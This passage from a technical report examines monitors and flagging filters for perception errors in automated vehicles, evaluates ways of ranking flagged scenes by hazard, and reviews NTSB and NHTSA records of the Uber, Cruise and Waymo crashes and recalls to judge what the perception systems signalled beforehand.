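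This definition leaves out missed pedestrians and cyclists, so the real share could be higher. But one missed frame rarely causes a crash. In the system Salvi and colleagues considered, the tracker loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and a collision follows after five more. At ten frames per second, the system would have to miss the car for 1.4 seconds.

Their monitor predicts misses from the driving conditions, without using the detector's confidence. It groups training images by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and learns for each group whether the detector is reliable. The groups are fuzzy, which means that an image can belong to a group to some degree:

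μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here o describes the image's conditions, p is the typical image of the group and σ is the group's spread. An image at distance σ from p has a membership of 0.5. One group that the monitor learned to treat as unreliable consists of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights.

To evaluate the monitor, they used the three measures by Guerin and colleagues in their simplest form, where each image counts as either 0 or 1. Safety gain is then the share of images with a hazardous miss that the monitor flags, residual hazard the share with one that it doesn't flag, and availability cost the share that it flags without need. Precision follows directly:

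precision = safety gain / (safety gain + availability cost)

The first three columns of the table give percentages of all images. The last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 | 0.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 | 0.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 | 0.3% |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 | 0.6% |
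| Fuzzy monitor | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0% |

The fuzzy monitor raised by far the fewest unnecessary alarms, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it can improve safety with little downside, because its residual hazard is low. The residual hazard is low only because hazardous misses are rare, and it would be the same without a monitor. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses by flagging more than three-quarters of the images.

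The rates correspond to only about a dozen hazardous misses, so small differences between the monitors mean little. But every monitor's precision is close to the base rate, which suggests that weather and image quality alone are almost no help in predicting whether a miss will be hazardous. Predicting that requires knowing where the object is and what the vehicle is about to do.

### Ranking flags by hazard

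The simplest ranking uses distance from the vehicle or from its planned path. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) divided the area around a test car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and estimated a lidar detector's miss rate in each. The detector worked better near the car, where they consider events generally more critical. An unranked list of misses would therefore give too much weight to distant objects.

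Time to collision adds speed. It is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead of a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 2.7 seconds away. Le and colleagues combined it with the sideways distance y in metres:

risk = (1 / TTC) × max(0, (2.2 − |y|) / 2.2)

A car with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds has a risk of 0.52 if it is half a metre to the side, and 0 if it is 3.5 metres to the side, in the next lane.

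A better test is whether the vehicle's plan would change. Suppose a reviewer, or a more accurate detector in the data centre, finds a pedestrian whom the vehicle missed. Developers can add the pedestrian to the recorded scene, run the planner again and compare the two plans. A car travelling at 15 m/s must brake at 2.8 m/s² (v²/2d) to stop within 40 metres, and at 7.5 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, to stop within 15 metres. If the car was already going to stop at a red light before reaching the pedestrian, the plan stays the same and developers can move the flag down the list, even though the time to collision was short.

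This method repeats the planner's mistakes. If the planner ignores the added pedestrian, the plan does not change and a serious hazard ends up at the bottom of the list. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) can be used to check for this. It contains 3,181 nuScenes images with a hazard edited in, and measures how often a planner responds with the safe action defined for that hazard. People inspected 168 of the edited images and accepted 163.

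Unnecessary actions can be hazardous too. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) pairs the sensible action in a scene with the one a system might take if it relied on appearance alone. Its 112 pairs cover failures to react to oddly presented hazards and reactions to harmless things. For example, a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement is harmless if the car drives past, but braking hard for it in fast traffic is dangerous. A ranking based only on possible collisions with the pictured object would miss this danger.

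Task-aware novelty detection applies the same idea to the score itself, by giving more weight to the parts of the image that influence driving. With an autoencoder, the weighted reconstruction error is

e = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ measures how strongly pixel i affects the steering or the plan. Suppose a strange billboard covers 50,000 pixels and a tyre in the lane covers 500, with the same error at each pixel. Without weights, the billboard contributes 100 times as much to the score. If its pixels have a weight of 0.001 and the tyre's a weight of 1, the tyre contributes ten times as much as the billboard. The attention maps in ThirdEye could supply such weights. But if the driving network ignores the tyre, the tyre's weight will be close to zero, and the score will ignore it as well.

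Distance and time to collision have a similar weakness, because the vehicle can't calculate them for a pedestrian it fails to detect. Ranking is more reliable in the data centre, where developers can use slower detectors, later frames and human labels.

A good ranking could still save much of the reviewers' time. Suppose it removes 95% of the harmless flags in the example with 80% recall and keeps 90% of the hazardous ones. Reviewers would then see 572 scenes instead of 10,079, and 72 of them, or 13%, would be hazardous. They would miss eight more hazardous errors, for a total of 28.

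### Testing whether a ranking finds the hazard

Testing a ranking requires scenes in which people have marked the object that mattered. *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) provides 200 dashcam videos with labelled objects and the moment when the driver reacted to a hazard. At that moment, a video contains between 1 and 18 potential hazards, most often three. The paper's baseline picks the object closest to the centre of the image, a crude version of ranking by closeness to the vehicle's path.

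To discourage guessing, the scoring divides the number of correctly identified hazards by the number of true hazards or the number of guesses, whichever is larger. A method that names all three candidates when only one is the hazard scores 1/3. More than 10,000 of the labelled objects are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, so the videos also test whether a method can recognise a hazard while it is still far away. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that the competition had no separate validation and test sets, which makes it hard to tell whether a successful method would work on new videos.

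The follow-up benchmark, 2COOOL, has about 700 videos. AlShami and colleagues labelled each one as a hazard, an accident or no incident, and added the time until the event and the severity of any crash. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a ranking puts severe and imminent events first. But both collections were assembled to contain hazards, so neither can show how many of the scenes a fleet flags would be harmless.

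### From repeated flags to a triggering condition

To reduce a hazard, developers need to know which condition causes the error. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, a 2023 Bosch study, Adee, Gansch and colleagues developed a method for finding such conditions and tried it on a lidar detector, mostly with motorway recordings.

Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which. In theirs, weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. The detector's chance of missing an object depends on reflections, on occlusion and on whether the object is partly outside the field of view. The probabilities come from counts in the training data. If the detector missed 300 of 1,000 heavily occluded objects, the probability of a miss under that condition is 30%.

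The software then looks for results to which this model assigns a low probability. Missing a car in plain view, for example, might have a probability of only 1%, while missing a heavily hidden one is not unusual. Each result receives a p-value, which is roughly the share of training results that were at least as improbable. The software flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects have p-values below 5%, so two such objects are enough in a scene with 20. On average, it flagged 3.7% of the test scenes.

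Two surprising misses in one scene may be a coincidence, or they may share a cause that the diagram leaves out. Adee and colleagues describe telling these apart as separating randomness from lack of knowledge. In a first attempt, experts reviewed the scenes flagged by the test for missed objects. They suggested a possible new condition in 33 of 62 scenes and classed the other 29 as acceptable random occurrences. In similar tests, they found candidates in 65 of 121 scenes for unexpected occlusion and 13 of 23 for reflection. The researchers stress that a scene classed as random could still contain a condition the experts failed to recognise.

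Experts can also see a pattern where there is none, so each candidate needs a test. The researchers add it to the diagram, recalculate the probabilities and count the flagged scenes again. If the candidate explains the misses, those misses become less surprising and the number of flagged scenes falls.

| Candidate condition for missed objects | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
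| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or city | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The experts had named traffic density in 20 scenes and vehicle activity in 11, so both looked plausible before the test. The result for motorway versus city was inconclusive, mainly because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from cities. Five scenes showed cars loaded on a trailer, but the researchers could not test this candidate because they had no labels for it. In eight scenes, the experts noticed mistakes in the ground-truth labels, so some apparent misses may not have been detector errors.

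An accepted candidate, such as dense traffic, may only accompany whatever causes the misses, as Adee and colleagues acknowledge. It is also not yet a triggering condition under ISO 21448, which must contribute to hazardous behaviour. To check both, developers would have to vary the condition in simulation or on a test track, keep the rest of the scene the same, and observe the misses and the vehicle's response.

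Flagged scenes alone can also mislead a fleet operator, because the score affects which conditions appear in them. If an OOD score reacts to rain, most flagged scenes will be rainy even if the detector works perfectly in rain. The operator therefore has to compare error rates with and without rain, including in a random sample of unflagged scenes.

### Why harmless flags may be worth keeping

A harmless error can expose a weakness that is dangerous elsewhere. Suppose a detector misses a low flatbed trailer parked in a driveway. The miss has no effect there, but it could be dangerous if the same trailer stood across the lane. If the ratio in the test by Salvi and colleagues applied to this weakness, a fleet using the detector would make about 80 harmless misses for every hazardous one. Even a score that flagged only half of the harmless misses would provide about 40 examples, on average, before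 the first dangerous encounter, but a fleet that deleted every benign flag would lose them.

Harmless errors also help in finding a cause because they provide more cases to compare. The experts at Bosch could test traffic density because it appeared in many scenes, none of which had to be dangerous. If they had first removed every miss that did not threaten the vehicle, too few might have remained to show a pattern.

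This argument applies mainly to benign flagged scenes in which the detector makes an error. If it correctly boxes a carnival float, the scene reveals no weakness. Some errors may also be harmless wherever they occur, although that is difficult to know in advance. For example, reporting pedestrians in shop-window reflections seems harmless, but the same error could be dangerous if a pedestrian's reflection in a polished tanker appears in the lane ahead.

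A fleet can keep a record of each harmless flagged scene without storing all its sensor data. Ten seconds of raw data can take up 400 gigabytes, so the 9,999 harmless scenes in the example would need about 4 petabytes. Storing only a 20-megabyte video clip and the detector's boxes for each scene would reduce the total to about 200 gigabytes. Developers can use these records to group similar errors and request full recordings when an error recurs.

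## Crash investigations and recalls: what perception reported beforehand

Public documents on a few crashes and recalls of automated vehicles describe how the software interpreted its surroundings before something went wrong. Some show a signal that could have flagged the scene. The documents also help separate faults in perception from faults in prediction (estimating where other road users will go) and planning (deciding what the vehicle does).

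### Tempe: changing labels and lost history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 110 metres away. The system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

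| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
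| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have moved about 6 metres sideways between the first detection and the last row of the table, but the software repeatedly dropped the earlier positions that showed this movement.

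Even a steadier label might not have produced a correct prediction. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The wrong labels were perception errors, but the discarded history and the lack of a goal for such pedestrians were faults in prediction.

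The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the system allowed, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. At the hardest braking the system allowed, stopping from 44 mph takes about 41 metres, so the car would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact, about three seconds after the label began changing.

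The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### Could a data filter have found the Tempe fault earlier?

A check for class changes over time, like the checks for flicker, would have flagged this track. The car's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the instability did not trigger a warning. It is unclear whether an uncertainty score would have risen, because a classifier can switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and be confident both times, and the NTSB published the labels without confidence values.

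The radar and lidar labels, assigned within 0.4 seconds of each other, also differed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the same crash, the system combined lidar, radar and camera data to classify each object, and gave priority to certain tracking methods and to recent observations. A filter that received only the combined result could have detected the changes in classification over time, but might have missed a disagreement between the sensors.

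The useful scenes for a data filter would have been earlier ones. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Some of those encounters probably produced the same changing labels without any danger, for instance because the pedestrian had already left the lane. Together, flags on these harmless scenes could have revealed the fault before anyone was hurt.

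The NTSB does not report how often labels changed for other objects, so the number of other flags reviewers would have had to look through is unknown. If a car tracked 1,000 objects an hour and the label changed for 2% of them, the check would produce 20 flags an hour. Ranking the flags by whether the object was moving towards the car's path would have helped, but the software discarded the history needed to calculate this, so developers would have had to recover the movement from the stored positions.

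Uber also knew without a flag that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks, since its operator training included jaywalkers. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the anticipated risk of its system's limitations. In ISO 21448's terms, this looks more like a known hazardous scenario that Uber had left to the operator than an unknown one.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake without the delay. Uber then ran a simulation with a version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. That version differed in several ways, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed.

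### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

In the US, companies report safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update, and the company's report describes the fault that the update corrects.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the system detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. The software wrongly treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

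Cruise attributes the collision to faulty prediction, and its report describes no missed detection or changing label. A detector could have been correctly and highly confident about the rear section throughout. Comparing the bus's predicted and measured positions would have been a more promising signal. For example, if the software expected the bus to continue at 5 m/s but the bus braked to a stop within one second, the rear section would end up 2.5 metres behind its predicted position. Cruise did not publish such measurements, so it is unclear how early the difference would have appeared.

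A software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision, introduced the fault. Recordings from earlier drives could have revealed it only if Cruise had replayed them through the new software. A software update can therefore make a fleet's collection of flagged scenes out of date even if the roads stay the same.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane, and kept going after the first collision. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed this way. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

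The repeated collision shows that cars with the same software can share an error. An OOD score might have been high for this unusual combination of vehicles, even if the detector had boxed both correctly. But a filter that sends scenes to reviewers would have done little to help the second car, which arrived only minutes after the first. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days later.

Waymo listed the cause of the defect as "not reported". Its description mentions only prediction, but perception may have contributed, for example by giving the wrong orientation for the backwards pickup. The filing contains too little detail to rule this out.

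### A utility pole and two later recalls

Perception does appear in the recall that followed a collision in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. A Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
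- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car keep its distance.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would cause. So the perception system apparently detected the pole but misjudged its importance. A search for missed objects would not have found this error. Comparing perception with the map might not have helped either, because the map also lacked the information that should have kept the car away.

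The last two conditions also mean the error could have occurred many times without affecting the driving. A search of driving events would have missed it whenever the car passed the pole without pulling over. An uncertainty score might have flagged those drives if the damage score had been unstable or close to a threshold. Waymo did not publish the damage score or how it changed as the car approached.

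Two recalls from 2026 are harder to classify. In the first, NHTSA says Waymo vehicles may slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the software had reacted to something, but NHTSA does not give the cause in its summary. In the second, NHTSA says vehicles may enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA does not give a cause in that summary either, but incomplete perception is plausible because Waymo plans to update the software to detect when a vehicle is in such a zone.

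### School buses: failures after a software fix

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Schools supplied further evidence. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 violations in Austin, Texas, and asked whether the company had fixed the software.

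Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, but sometimes drove on because the software then determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. A release on 20 August 2025 had changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users, which made it more likely to treat the car as being in the way. The fault thus combined a prediction with a planning rule about not blocking priority vehicles. The report does not attribute it to perception, so even a perfect score for perception errors would not have flagged it.

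On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo identified this event through its own field monitoring, three days before the first of 12 related citations. In October, its engineers found the fault while analysing why such events had become more frequent. Waymo doesn't describe the monitoring in detail, but a search for illegal manoeuvres would be enough to find these events without any uncertainty score. The citations continued until 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the update.

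The update reached all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA still has to determine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, so it has not attributed them to perception or any other part of the system. Waymo told reporters that it had improved the vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

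One incident after the update came close to a successful live flag. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

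The question suggests that the software was unsure about the bus or its signals, which would be perceptual uncertainty. But the preliminary report does not identify what triggered the question, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The case also illustrates that a flag's usefulness depends on the review that follows. The NTSB is also investigating a later case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

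### Why incident records cannot measure a score

Investigators look at these scenes because something went wrong, so their records contain no false alarm rate. Suppose labels had changed before eight out of ten crashes. A label change would only double the odds of a crash if labels also changed in 40% of ordinary scenes, but it would multiply the odds by 800 if they changed in 0.1%. The ten crash reports would be identical either way. Hindsight also makes the signal look clearer, because investigators already know which of the many tracked objects to examine.

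Detailed records are also scarce. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists only two completed cases, in Tempe and Las Vegas. The Tempe report gives labels timed to a tenth of a second. Cruise and Waymo wrote their four recall reports themselves. Each is a few pages long, and none includes a confidence value or an OOD score from before the event.

Regulators may receive much more than the public. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each school-bus incident, how its system detects and classifies stopped school buses, and how many times each vehicle had encountered one. NHTSA could use the number of encounters to calculate how often the cars fail. It also asked for video renderings of the predicted and planned paths, with additional views of perception where needed to explain a decision. None of its 12 requests specifically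 mentions uncertainty scores or the scenes they flagged. Bot Mutiny notes that in the 2026 query, NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

If a score leads developers to a perception error and they correct it before a crash, there may be no investigation or recall, so these successes normally don't appear in public records. Several of the recalls described here concern prediction, but this is not good evidence that perception rarely fails. Existing filters may find perception errors more easily than prediction errors, so developers may correct more of them before they cause an incident. The public cases would then be mostly faults that the filters were not designed to detect.
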